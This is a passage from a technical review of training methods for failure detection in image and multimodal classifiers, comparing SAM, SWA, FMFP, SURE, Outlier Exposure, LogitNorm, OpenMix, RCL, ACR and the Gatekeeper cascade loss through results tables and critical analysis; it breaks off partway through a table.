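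FMFP had mixed effects on the detection of images from unknown classes. Using MSP, Zhu and colleagues measured how often an image from a known class had higher confidence than one from an unknown class. FMFP raised this figure by three to four points for networks trained on CIFAR-10. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, it lowered the figure from 76.8% to 71.3% for a DenseNet and from 74.2% to 72.9% for a ResNet110, although both became more accurate and better at detecting their own errors. FMFP could therefore make a system worse at rejecting unfamiliar inputs even when it improves accuracy.

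### Independent reruns and SURE

In *SURE*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared standard training, SAM, SWA and FMFP on five kinds of network. They followed many of Zhu and colleagues' settings, held back 10% of the training images to choose hyperparameters, and ran each experiment three times. They tested four convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. The fifth network was DeiT-B, a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, which they fine-tuned on the two CIFAR datasets.

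FMFP raised average accuracy in all 14 comparisons, by 0.35 to 4.8 points. AUROC also rose in all 14, but only from 86.33% to 86.36% for a VGG network on Tiny-ImageNet. That network's accuracy rose from 59.5% to 63.0%, and by the same split as before, accuracy accounts for about 90% of its AURC gain.

SWA alone did not reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10 for the ResNet-18 or the DenseNet in these reruns. The table shows a drop for the WideResNet, from 95.71% to 94.86%, but the SWA figure is probably a copying error, because all four of the WideResNet's CIFAR-10 figures for SWA, including their standard deviations, are identical to the DenseNet's.

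SURE itself adds three more techniques to SAM and SWA. One is the correctness ranking loss. Another is RegMixup, which keeps the ordinary loss on the original images and adds a second loss on heavily blended ones, whereas plain mixup trains only on blends. The third is a cosine classifier, which replaces the network's last layer. For image features $f(x)$ and a learned vector $w_k$ for each class, its logits are

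$$z_k = \tau\,\frac{f(x)\cdot w_k}{\|f(x)\|_2\,\|w_k\|_2}$$

where $\tau$ is a constant. Only the angle between the features and the class vector matters, so the network cannot raise its confidence by making the features longer. Li and colleagues expect an ambiguous image to lie at similar angles to several classes and so to get lower confidence. The full combination gave these results:

| Dataset and network | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, FMFP | Accuracy, SURE | AUROC, standard | AUROC, FMFP | AUROC, SURE |
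|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 75.87% | 77.82% | 80.49% | 87.00% | 88.59% | 88.73% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG | 72.43% | 74.77% | 76.51% | 85.69% | 87.58% | 87.59% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 75.14% | 78.33% | 80.02% | 86.22% | 87.92% | 88.78% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 79.15% | 81.66% | 83.71% | 88.21% | 89.51% | 90.33% |
| CIFAR-100, DeiT-B | 89.71% | 90.53% | 91.18% | 90.40% | 91.15% | 90.85% |
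| Tiny-ImageNet, VGG | 59.52% | 62.95% | 63.75% | 86.33% | 86.36% | 86.12% |
| CIFAR-10, DeiT-B | 98.28% | 98.76% | 98.92% | 95.76% | 97.15% | 94.37% |

SURE was the most accurate method in every row, but on DeiT-B with CIFAR-10 it was worse at failure detection than standard training, as measured by AUROC. It made 108 errors on the 10,000 test images, against 124 for FMFP, but its AURC, where lower is better, was almost twice as high (0.00086 against 0.00046). RegMixup is probably the cause, because using it alone raised this network's accuracy to 98.90% and lowered its AUROC to 94.30%.

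### What each part of SURE contributes

Li and colleagues tested many combinations of the five techniques with the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100:

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.87 ± 0.31% | 87.00% | 0.0694 |
| Cosine classifier | 74.05 ± 0.18% | 86.82% | 0.0781 |
| SAM | 76.60 ± 0.21% | 87.72% | 0.0630 |
| SWA | 77.65 ± 0.19% | 88.55% | 0.0559 |
| FMFP | 77.82 ± 0.08% | 88.59% | 0.0550 |
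| FMFP, CRL | 77.71 ± 0.54% | 88.21% | 0.0562 |
| FMFP, RegMixup | 79.04 ± 0.50% | 88.89% | 0.0501 |
| FMFP, RegMixup, CRL | 79.17 ± 0.30% | 88.70% | 0.0500 |
| FMFP, RegMixup, cosine classifier | 79.88 ± 0.07% | 88.50% | 0.0486 |
| All five (SURE) | 80.49 ± 0.18% | 88.73% | 0.0458 |

On its own, the cosine classifier lowered accuracy by 1.8 points, almost nine times the standard error, and did not improve the ranking. Adding it to FMFP and RegMixup raised accuracy, so a component that looks harmful alone may still be useful in combination. Adding CRL to FMFP gave no improvement, perhaps because both methods limit the same kind of overfitting.

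FMFP lowered the normalised score $q$ from 0.180 to 0.145, and SURE also scored 0.145. By this measure, SURE ranks predictions no better than FMFP, and its further improvement in AURC comes entirely from making fewer errors.

Two years later, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, removed parts of SURE one at a time with a different training recipe. Two of the researchers, Xi Shen and Xuanlong Yu, had also worked on SURE, so this is not a fully independent test. On CIFAR-100, removing both the cosine classifier and CRL, which left RegMixup, SAM and SWA, changed a ResNet-18's accuracy from 80.55% to 80.68% and its AURC from 0.0446 to 0.0437. Both changes are within the variation between runs.

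In these experiments, adding the flat-minima methods SAM and SWA to RegMixup raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 1.3 points, from 79.35%, and cut AURC by 16%, from 0.0517. Li and colleagues then replaced SAM with a milder variant and SWA with an exponential moving average, in which older weights gradually lose influence. This barely changed accuracy or AURC.

The final system, SURE+, also trains on images mixed with pictures of textures. It reached an accuracy of 81.66% and an AURC of 0.0394, but those last gains came from the additional images, not from flat minima.

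### Vision transformers and pretrained models

Flat-minima training also helped the two extensively pretrained networks that Li and colleagues tested in 2024 and 2026, although such networks have less room to improve. Fine-tuning DeiT-B with FMFP reduced its errors on the CIFAR-10 test set from 172 to 124 and roughly halved its AURC.

In the 2026 experiments, the researchers fine-tuned DINOv3 ViT-L/16, a much larger vision transformer from 2025, on ImageNet. With RegMixup alone, the model had an accuracy of 87.07% and an AURC of 0.0283. Adding SAM and SWA raised accuracy to 88.02% and lowered AURC to 0.0245. Higher accuracy accounts for about two thirds of that improvement in AURC. The researchers repeated only their CIFAR experiments, so the spread between ImageNet runs is unknown.

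SAM also raised accuracy by about four points for the smaller vision transformers that Tan and colleagues trained on ImageNet, but flatness may not be the reason. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025), SAM raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 76.7% to 83.3% and cut its ECE from 0.154 to 0.083. Yet the SAM network ended in a sharper minimum than the baseline network by all three sharpness measures in the experiment, and by one of them it was five times as sharp. Training with data augmentation instead of SAM gave 90.5% accuracy and a much sharper minimum than SAM did.

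This may be because a network that fits its training labels with almost 100% confidence has a loss so close to zero that small changes to the weights hardly affect it. The loss then looks flat because the network is overconfident. SAM's benefits for accuracy and confidence therefore don't depend on reaching a flatter minimum by these measures, and a low sharpness value isn't evidence that a network will detect its errors well.

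None of these experiments used medical images, although hospitals are a common example of where failure detection would be useful. Medical datasets are often small and imbalanced, and the CIFAR-100 and long-tailed results suggest that flat-minima training would help accuracy under those conditions. However, these results cannot establish that it would help on scans from a new hospital or machine.

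### Training cost and equal computation

SAM's second gradient makes each step take about twice as long. SWA adds almost nothing to the cost of an ordinary run.

The amount of computation FMFP needs depends on when SAM is active. If SAM is active only for the last 80 of 200 epochs, as Zhu and colleagues' starting checkpoint implies, the run needs as many gradients as 280 ordinary epochs, or 40% more than standard training. If SAM is active throughout, the run needs the equivalent of 400 ordinary epochs. SURE needs about four times the computation of standard training, because RegMixup adds a blended batch to every original one and SAM computes two gradients for both.

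In their main comparisons, Zhu and colleagues trained the ordinary and SAM networks for the same number of epochs, so the ordinary networks used about half the computation. Training them for longer might close part of the gap. The difference in computation seems unlikely to explain all of SAM's advantage in accuracy, because Foret and colleagues let ordinary networks train for up to twice as many epochs and SAM was still more accurate. Extra epochs of ordinary training might even worsen failure detection, because of the reliable overfitting that Zhu and colleagues observed. A direct test would compare SAM with an ordinary network at equal computation and report accuracy, AUROC and AURC for both.

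SWA takes nearly the same compute as standard training. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, SWA alone achieved 88 to 91% of FMFP's improvement in AURC for the ResNet110 and the WideResNet on both CIFAR datasets. For the DenseNet, it achieved 77% on CIFAR-100 and 50% on CIFAR-10. In the 2024 reruns by Li and colleagues, it achieved 94% for the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and 97% on Tiny-ImageNet. Someone training a convolutional network on a fixed compute budget could therefore start with SWA and add SAM only if the remaining improvement is worth the extra compute.

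The fine-tuned DeiT-B is an exception. On CIFAR-10, SWA achieved only about 30% of FMFP's improvement in AURC, while SAM alone achieved about three quarters. Fine-tuning takes much less compute than training from scratch, so doubling the compute may be easier to justify.

Adapting a pretrained model can also replace training from scratch. *Towards Efficient and General-Purpose Few-Shot Misclassification Detection for Vision-Language Models* (2025) tunes only the text prompts of a model already trained on images and their descriptions. The method needed 30 epochs, 15% as many as the conventional methods, and 0.8% of the training images, and its results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were competitive with those of CRL and FMFP. However, the large pretrained model takes up more GPU memory.

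## Training on outliers and synthetic failures

A well-fitted network makes few errors on its training data, so training can use outliers and artificially damaged inputs instead, on which the network should also have low confidence. The first losses for such inputs were designed for out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, and they reduced accuracy without improving failure detection. Later methods designed for failure detection have usually raised accuracy, but much of that gain seems to come from data augmentation.

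### Outlier Exposure and LogitNorm

Outlier Exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, proposed, adds a second dataset of images that belong to none of the $K$ known classes. On each of these outliers $x'$, the loss is lowest when the network gives every class the same probability:

$$L = -\log p_y(x) - \frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x')$$

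They fine-tuned already trained classifiers with this loss for ten epochs. On CIFAR-10, the share of known-class images rejected at a threshold that catches 95% of outliers fell from 34.9% to 9.5%. They set $\lambda$ to 0.5 for images and considered the effect on accuracy negligible at that value.

LogitNorm needs no outliers. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, traced the overconfidence caused by cross-entropy to logit vectors that keep getting longer during training. Doubling the logits $(2, 1, 0)$ to $(4, 2, 0)$, for example, leaves the prediction the same but raises its MSP from 0.67 to 0.87 and cuts the loss from 0.41 to 0.14. LogitNorm removes this incentive by dividing the logits by their length during training:

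$$L_{\text{LN}} = -\log\frac{e^{z_y/(\tau\|z\|_2)}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/(\tau\|z\|_2)}}$$

Both logit vectors in the example now have the same loss, so only a change of direction can reduce it. After training, the confidence is the MSP of the original logits. When a CIFAR-10 network was tested on unknown images of house numbers, LogitNorm cut the share it accepted from 50.3% to 8.0%, at a threshold that accepts 95% of known images. Wei and colleagues report that LogitNorm maintained accuracy.

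In their 2024 audit, Zhu and colleagues found losses of accuracy with both methods:

| Dataset and network | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, Outlier Exposure | Accuracy, LogitNorm | AUROC, standard | AUROC, Outlier Exposure | AUROC, LogitNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | 94.30% | 93.76% | 92.64% | 90.13% | 90.02% | 88.82% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 95.91% | 95.53% | 95.50% | 93.14% | 93.09% | 91.06% |
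| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 94.78% | 94.14% | 93.59% | 93.14% | 91.44% | 88.70% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet110 | 73.3% | 71.2% | 71.7% | 84.91% | 83.81% | 79.56% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 80.8% | 79.0% | 79.1% | 88.50% | 86.36% | 82.23% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 77.0% | 73.5% | 73.1% | 86.20% | 84.25% | 78.14% |

The CIFAR-100 accuracies for Outlier Exposure are derived from AURC and E-AURC. Accuracy and AUROC fell in all twelve comparisons, although the AUROC losses for Outlier Exposure on two of the CIFAR-10 networks are negligible. Training length may explain some of the disagreement with Hendrycks and colleagues, who fine-tuned for only ten epochs, while the audit's networks were trained for 200.

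Outlier Exposure damages the ranking much as label smoothing does, because it also rewards spreading probability evenly over the known classes. *OpenMix* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) reports that during training with Outlier Exposure, the average confidence of correct predictions fell and the features of each class became more compact relative to the distance between classes. Compact features help a classifier reject unknown classes, but misclassified images lie among the known classes, where tighter clusters make them harder to tell from correctly classified ones.

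### Why the two tasks reject different inputs

Chow's rule rejects an input when no known class is probable enough. For OOD detection, the best rule instead compares how common the input is among known and unknown classes. If a share $\pi$ of all inputs comes from known classes, Zhu and colleagues give the rule for accepting an input as

$$\frac{p(x\mid\text{known})}{p(x\mid\text{unknown})} > \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

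Suppose two equally common classes have normal distributions on a single feature, with centres at −2 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1. Half of all inputs are outliers, spread evenly between −10 and 10. With a reject cost of 0.2, Chow's rule rejects inputs between −0.35 and 0.35, where the classes overlap. The density rule accepts all of these and rejects everything below −3.66 or above 3.66. An input at $x=6$ is almost certainly an outlier, but if it belonged to a known class, that class would almost certainly be the one centred at 2.

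The two regions can overlap. If the centres were at −3 and 3, inputs near zero would be so rare in both classes that the density rule would reject them too. This is why MSP, which is low between classes, works reasonably well for both tasks.

The tasks are also compatible in principle. If accepting an outlier costs as much as an error, the best rule accepts an input when

$$P(\text{known}\mid x)\cdot\max_y P(y\mid x,\text{known}) \ge 1-c$$

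This product is low both between the classes and far from them, so a network could use one score for both purposes. However, training it with a loss that targets only the first factor can damage its estimate of the second.

### OpenMix

OpenMix changes both the outliers and their labels. It adds an extra class for outliers and blends each outlier with a training image in the same way as mixup:

$$\tilde x = \lambda x + (1-\lambda)\,x_{\text{out}}, \qquad \tilde y = \lambda\, y + (1-\lambda)\,y_{K+1}$$

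In OpenMix, a blend of 60% cat and 40% outlier has a target of 0.6 for "cat" and 0.4 for an extra class. If the outlier's share were split evenly among the ten known classes instead, as in Outlier Exposure, the target would be 0.64 for "cat" and 0.04 for each of the other nine. OpenMix therefore lowers confidence in "cat" without raising the probability of any wrong known class. The network also trains on the original images with the ordinary loss. At test time, it can predict only the known classes.

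Zhu and colleagues argue that ordinary training puts few examples in the sparse regions between clusters of features, so the network never learns to be uncertain there, and that the blends fill those regions. They used 300,000 random photographs as outliers, after removing any that showed CIFAR classes. They also tested RegMixup, the part of SURE that blends pairs of training images:

| Dataset and network | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, RegMixup | Accuracy, OpenMix | AUROC, standard | AUROC, RegMixup | AUROC, OpenMix |
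|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | 94.30 ± 0.06% | 95.10 ± 0.23% | 94.98 ± 0.20% | 90.13% | 89.40% | 92.09% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 95.91 ± 0.07% | 97.10 ± 0.14% | 97.16 ± 0.10% | 93.14% | 92.31% | 94.81% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 94.78 ± 0.16% | 95.50 ± 0.03% | 95.51 ± 0.23% | 93.14% | 92.02% | 93.57% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet110 | 73.30 ± 0.25% | 76.15 ± 0.14% | 75.77 ± 0.35% | 84.91% | 84.80% | 85.83% |
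| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 80.76 ± 0.18% | 82.50 ± 0.30% | 82.63 ± 0.06% | 88.50% | 88.33% | 89.06% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 76.96 ± 0.20% | 78.68 ± 0.45% | 78.97 ± 0.31% | 86.20% | 87.14% | 87.45% |

OpenMix raised both accuracy and AUROC in every row. For the WideResNet on CIFAR-10, it also halved AURC, from 0.0048 to 0.0023.

### Outliers or augmentation?

RegMixup reached almost the same accuracy as OpenMix without using outliers. On CIFAR-10 with the WideResNet, RegMixup gained 1.19 points and OpenMix gained 1.25, and the two differed by no more than 0.4 points in any of the six comparisons. Both methods blend images in similar proportions, and at each step both process an extra batch that the ordinary networks did not get. Most or all of the accuracy gain therefore comes from heavy blending, perhaps helped by the extra computation.

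The outliers and the extra class in OpenMix seem to improve the ranking of predictions by confidence. RegMixup lowered AUROC in five of the six comparisons, while OpenMix raised it in all six and scored higher than RegMixup every time.

OpenMix adds an extra class for outliers and blends outliers with training images, and neither change works alone. Training on unblended outliers with the extra class lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 0.3 points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.8 to 2.1 points on CIFAR-100, and had mixed effects on AUROC. Blending without the extra class, with the outlier's share of the label spread over the known classes, lowered both accuracy and AUROC in all six cases.

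The strength of the blending mattered much more for accuracy than for AUROC. Zhu and colleagues draw $\lambda$ from a distribution with a parameter $\alpha$. A small $\alpha$ gives blends that consist almost entirely of one image, and a large $\alpha$ gives nearly equal ones. For the ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, they found:

| Blending | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 94.30 ± 0.06% | 90.13% | 0.0095 |
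| $\alpha=0.1$ | 92.76 ± 0.91% | 92.04% | 0.0093 |
| $\alpha=1$ | 94.59 ± 0.19% | 92.19% | 0.0066 |
| $\alpha=10$ | 94.98 ± 0.20% | 92.09% | 0.0063 |
| $\alpha=20$ | 95.12 ± 0.17% | 92.45% | 0.0060 |

At $\alpha=0.1$, AUROC was already two points higher than with standard training, but accuracy was 1.5 points lower and AURC was hardly better. Strong blending kept the improvement in ranking and also raised accuracy.

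How the outlier is added to the image can also matter. With CutMix, which pastes a rectangular patch of one image into another, the ResNet110's AUROC rose further, to 93.45%, but its accuracy fell to 93.73%, a drop within the variation between runs. The DenseNet's accuracy on CIFAR-100 also fell with CutMix, from 76.96% to 75.92%.

The content of the outliers matters less than one might expect. Even images of pure noise notably improved failure detection, though real photographs worked better. By contrast, Hendrycks and colleagues found that noisy copies of training images made poor outliers for OOD detection, because the network did not learn to recognise other kinds of anomaly.

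OpenMix also combines well with earlier methods. On CIFAR-10, adding it to CRL raised the ResNet110's accuracy from 93.63% to 94.85%, which is higher than with standard training. Adding it to FMFP raised the WideResNet's accuracy from 96.55% to 97.33% and cut AURC from 0.0023 to 0.0017. On datasets with rare classes, adding OpenMix to two specialised training methods raised accuracy by 2.9 to 5.0 points.

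The largest gains were on corrupted images. Averaged over all corruptions and severities, the ResNet110's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 72.3% to 82.0% and its AUROC from 79.9% to 85.0%. That comparison did not include a RegMixup network, so it is unclear how much of this gain required outliers.

OpenMix is still much worse than Outlier Exposure at detecting unknown classes. At a threshold that accepts 95% of images from known classes, a ResNet110 trained on CIFAR-10 accepted 52% of images from unknown classes with standard training, 40% with OpenMix and 5% with Outlier Exposure. A user who expects many unfamiliar inputs would still have to choose between the two methods.

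### Learning the two kinds of rejection in sequence

One way to avoid that choice is to train with both kinds of loss. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues tried this in *RCL* (2024) by adding LogitNorm to CRL. On CIFAR-100, CRL had raised a ResNet110's AUROC from 84.80% to 86.92%, and adding LogitNorm lowered it to 86.00%. The chance that a known image had higher confidence than an unknown one rose only from 71.97% to 73.97%, compared with 82.19% for LogitNorm alone.

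They describe joint training as worse than ordinary training at failure detection. Their plot over different values of $\tau$ supports this, but in their table joint training has a higher AUROC than ordinary training on both datasets. It is safer to conclude that joint training lost part of CRL's benefit and gained little of LogitNorm's. This may be because networks trained with cross-entropy or CRL were, on average, more confident about unknown images than about known images they misclassified, while the reverse was true with LogitNorm.

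Reliable Continual Learning, or RCL, therefore separates the two objectives in time. It starts from a network already trained with CRL or FMFP and fine-tunes it with LogitNorm for ten epochs, adding a penalty for moving away from the original weights $\theta^*$:

$$L = L_{\text{LN}} + \lambda\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2$$

$F_i$ is the Fisher information of weight $i$, so the penalty limits changes to the weights that most affect the predictions and lets the others move. Finally, RCL averages the original weights and those from all ten epochs.

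Without the penalty and averaging, fine-tuning the CRL network on CIFAR-100 maintained accuracy but raised AURC from 0.077 to 0.091, which erased everything CRL had gained. An accuracy check alone would have missed this damage. With RCL, AURC rose only to 0.081. The table gives the results before and after RCL, with the last column showing how often a known image has higher confidence than an unknown one:

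| Dataset and network | Starting method | Accuracy | AUROC | Known above unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | CRL | 93.66 → 93.63% | 93.61 → 93.59% | 91.13 → 94.33% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | CRL | 95.37 → 95.75% | 94.51 → 94.84% | 93.16 → 97.01% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet110 | CRL | 73.92 → 74.04% | 86.92 → 86.14% | 71.97 → 80.95% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | CRL | 80.67 → 80.26% | 88.63 → 88.46% | 76.70 → 82.24% |
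| CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | FMFP | 94.42 → 94.81% | 94.01 → 94.34% | 94.13 → 94.81% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | FMFP | 96.51 → 96.58% | 95.90 → 95.71% | 96.51 → 96.80% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet110 | FMFP | 75.87 → 75.71% | 86.86 → 87.11% | 72.91 → 79.12% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | FMFP | 82.05 → 81.48% | 90.09 → 89.35% | 79.85 → 83.11% |

Accuracy rose in four cases and fell in four, by at most 0.6 points in either direction. Using LogitNorm from the start of training caused larger drops in the same experiments, lowering the ResNet110's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.31% to 92.50% and the WideResNet's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 80.83% to 79.25%. It did not change the ResNet110's accuracy on CIFAR-100, unlike in the audit.

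Whether RCL is worthwhile depends on how many unknown inputs the user expects. For the FMFP WideResNet on CIFAR-100, RCL raised AURC on known classes from 0.037 to 0.041. When the test set contained as many unknown images as misclassified ones, AURC still rose, from 0.0926 to 0.0937, but AUROC for separating correct predictions from both kinds of failure improved from 88.4% to 89.3%. In the corresponding test of the CRL ResNet110, RCL improved both measures, lowering AURC from 0.139 to 0.124.

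### Synthetic conflicts between video, sound and motion

Some failures arise because sources of information conflict. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studied networks that recognise actions from video, sound and optical flow, which records how each part of the picture moves between frames. Each source has its own encoder and classifier, and a joint classifier makes the final prediction from all the features.

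On four datasets, the joint classifier was less confident than at least one of the separate classifiers much more often when its prediction was wrong. Adaptive Confidence Regularization, or ACR, penalises this difference. With two sources,

$$L_{\text{conf}} = \tfrac12\bigl[\max(0,\,\kappa_1-\kappa)+\max(0,\,\kappa_2-\kappa)\bigr]$$

where $\kappa$ is the joint confidence and $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ are the separate ones. If the joint classifier has a confidence of 0.7, video 0.9 and optical flow 0.6, the penalty is 0.1. Training can reduce it by raising the joint confidence or by lowering the confidence of the video classifier.

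The penalty does not depend on whether the prediction is right, so it could make errors more confident. Liu and colleagues expect cross-entropy to prevent that, making it easier to reduce the penalty by lowering the video classifier's confidence. This matches their measurements on HMDB51, a set of film and YouTube clips, where average joint confidence fell from 0.80 to 0.63 for wrong predictions and rose from 0.95 to 0.96 for correct ones.

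Their theoretical argument is weaker because it relies on the principle that extra information cannot increase uncertainty about the class, which holds only on average over inputs. If the sound in a clip contradicts the video, lower confidence may be right.

ACR's second part creates synthetic failures without outside data. It swaps a block of features between the two sources and assigns part of the label to an extra class, in proportion to the size of the block. If the largest permitted block has 256 features, a swap of 64 gives the true class a target of 0.75 and the extra class 0.25. These examples stay close to the original data. The network made the same prediction after swapping in 99.2% of cases, with confidence about 0.1 lower on average.

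With video and optical flow, ACR improved both accuracy and failure detection on all four datasets:

| Dataset | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, OpenMix | Accuracy, ACR | AUROC, standard | AUROC, OpenMix | AUROC, ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMDB51 | 86.20% | 87.12% | 87.23% | 88.28% | 90.13% | 92.02% |
| EPIC-Kitchens | 74.25% | 74.25% | 75.20% | 76.52% | 78.46% | 79.27% |
| HAC | 82.11% | 83.03% | 84.86% | 89.27% | 87.51% | 91.48% |
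| Kinetics-600 | 81.24% | 80.79% | 81.45% | 87.33% | 87.69% | 88.99% |

On HAC, which shows people, animals and cartoon characters, accuracy rose from 68.35% to 71.10% with optical flow and sound, and from 87.16% to 89.45% with all three sources. With video and sound, accuracy fell from 88.07% to 86.70%, although AUROC rose from 86.30% to 89.67%. The percentages fit a test set of 218 clips, so the fall in accuracy is three clips and the gain with all three sources is five. Liu and colleagues do not report the spread between runs.

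The accuracy gains also depended on the encoders. With two other encoders on HMDB51, ACR left accuracy unchanged at 85.40% and raised AUROC from 88.17% to 90.00%. OpenMix lowered accuracy to 84.26% and RegMixup to 81.30%, so their gains on CIFAR did not extend to this test.

Swapping features may help mainly as general regularisation. On HMDB51, the confidence penalty alone gave an AUROC of 90.32%. Adding feature swapping raised it to 92.02%. Setting random features to zero instead raised it to 91.24%, so more than half of the gain did not require a conflict between sources.

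Liu and colleagues also varied the largest permitted swap on HMDB51, without the confidence penalty:

| Largest swap | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No swapping | 86.20% | 88.28% | 0.0296 |
| 128 features | 86.66% | 88.27% | 0.0291 |
| 256 features | 86.43% | 90.55% | 0.0251 |
| 512 features | 85.97% | 90.98% | 0.0253 |

Larger swaps appear to reduce accuracy and improve ranking, but the entire drop in accuracy, from 86.66% to 85.97%, is about six clips out of 877. Raising the maximum swap size also changed the labels, because a swap of 64 features gives the extra class half the label when the maximum is 128 but an eighth when it is 512. If the trade-off is real, the middle setting offers the best balance, with an AUGRC (calculated from accuracy and AUROC) of 0.0203, compared with 0.0225 for the smallest maximum and 0.0207 for the largest.

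## Fine-tuning for confidence in model cascades and language models

A network that is too small for its task makes many errors even on its training data, so fine-tuning can lower its confidence in those errors directly, without outliers or synthetic failures. Such networks often form the first stage of a cascade, where they handle the inputs they are confident about and pass the rest to a larger model. The larger model can make up for some of the accuracy that the small one loses in fine-tuning. For language models, researchers have used reinforcement learning that rewards well-calibrated confidence as well as correct answers. This has generally reduced accuracy less, though the size of the reduction varies between experiments.

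### What a cascade needs from its small model

*I Know What I Don't Know* (Rabanser, Rauschmayr and colleagues, 2025) describes a cascade whose small model needs a fifth of the large model's computation. If the small model defers a share $r$ of the inputs to the large one, the cascade uses $0.2+r$ times the computation of running the large model on everything. At worst, the small model defers only inputs it would have classified correctly, which adds computation without correcting any errors. Ideally, it defers exactly the inputs it would get wrong. A small model that is right on 75% of inputs would then defer the other 25%, and the cascade would match the large model's accuracy with 0.45 times the computation. This assumes, as Rabanser and colleagues do, that the large model makes no errors that the small one avoids.

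Deferral performance, $s_d$, measures how close a cascade comes to this ideal. If the small model has accuracy $p_S$ and the large one $p_L$, deferring inputs at random raises joint accuracy linearly from $p_S$ to $p_L$ as $r$ grows. The ideal curve reaches $p_L$ when $r$ equals the small model's error rate. Deferral performance is the area between the actual curve and the random line, divided by the area between the ideal curve and the random line, so it is 0 for random deferral and 1 for ideal deferral.

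If the large model is equally likely to correct any of the small model's errors, the definition reduces to $s_d = 2\cdot\text{AUROC}-1$. Deferral performance then has the same weakness as AUROC, because it can rise while the small model gets worse. The average joint accuracy over all deferral rates depends on accuracy as well:

$$\frac{p_S+p_L}{2}+\frac{s_d}{2}\,p_S\,(p_L-p_S)$$

Suppose the large model is right 95% of the time, and fine-tuning lowers the small model's accuracy from 80% to 60% but raises its deferral performance from 0.6 to 0.9. Average joint accuracy then falls from 91.1% to 87.0%. With ideal deferral, the fine-tuned small model would still bring it only to 88.0%.

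### The Gatekeeper loss

Rabanser and colleagues first train the small model in the ordinary way and then fine-tune it with a loss they call Gatekeeper. It treats an example differently depending on whether the model currently classifies it correctly:

$$L=\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i\,\text{right}}-\log p_{y_i}(x_i)\;+\;\frac{1-\alpha}{N}\sum_{i\,\text{wrong}}\;\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k(x_i)\log\bigl(K\,p_k(x_i)\bigr)$$

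The first term is cross-entropy on the correct predictions. The second is lowest when the model gives all $K$ classes the same probability, much like the loss that Outlier Exposure applies to outliers. The weight $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1.

Take a model with three classes that gives a photograph of a dog 60% "cat", 30% "dog" and 10% "bird". The table shows how strongly each loss would push the three logits up or down, before weighting:

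| | Cat | Dog | Bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Push under cross-entropy | −0.60 | +0.70 | −0.10 |
| Push under Gatekeeper's second term | −0.23 | +0.09 | +0.14 |

Cross-entropy raises "dog" and lowers the other two. Gatekeeper raises "bird" more than "dog", although the photograph shows a dog. It would make the same change if the photograph showed a bird, because the second term does not contain the label. Gatekeeper therefore uses no information about the right answer when the prediction is wrong, at any value of $\alpha$.

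$\alpha$ controls how strongly the loss protects predictions that are already right. If the model assigns 80% probability to "cat" for a photograph of a cat, cross-entropy pushes the "cat" logit up by 0.20. With $\alpha=0.9$, the weighted pushes on that logit are +0.18 for the cat photograph and −0.02 for the dog photograph. With $\alpha=0.1$, they are +0.02 and −0.21.

All images share the same weights, so lowering the probability of "cat" for the dog photograph also lowers it for real cats that look similar. If another class overtakes "cat" on one of these, the model gets that image wrong, the loss stops using its label, and training pushes it towards equal probabilities too. A low $\alpha$ does little to prevent this. It also reduces how much the model learns from correctly classified dogs, which might otherwise have helped it recognise the misclassified one. An error close to equal probabilities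 may also flip to the right class by chance, and cross-entropy then reinforces the correct prediction. Rabanser and colleagues describe the overall result as the small model unlearning complex inputs in favour of easier ones.

### The sweep over α

In their experiments on image classifiers, Gatekeeper separated right from wrong predictions better than the untuned model did across the values of $\alpha$. Lower values gave better deferral, but the small model's accuracy generally fell as $\alpha$ approached zero. They report that deferral performance improved by a factor of 0.72 on CIFAR-100, which presumably means 72%, and by a factor of 2 on Tiny-ImageNet.

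Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann (2026), in *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations*, repeated the sweep with a small convolutional network and a ResNet-18 as the large model. In every cascade, the small network answered when its MSP was at least 0.7:

| Model | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 deferral performance | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 deferral performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
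| Small network alone, untuned | 75.2% | 0.674 | 35.7% | 0.496 |
| Cascade, $\alpha=0.1$ | 58.4% | 0.861 | 68.7% | 0.986 |
| Cascade, $\alpha=0.3$ | 87.8% | 0.788 | 70.8% | 0.804 |
| Cascade, $\alpha=0.5$ | 90.0% | 0.743 | 72.9% | 0.748 |
| Cascade, $\alpha=0.7$ | 91.0% | 0.731 | 73.7% | 0.714 |
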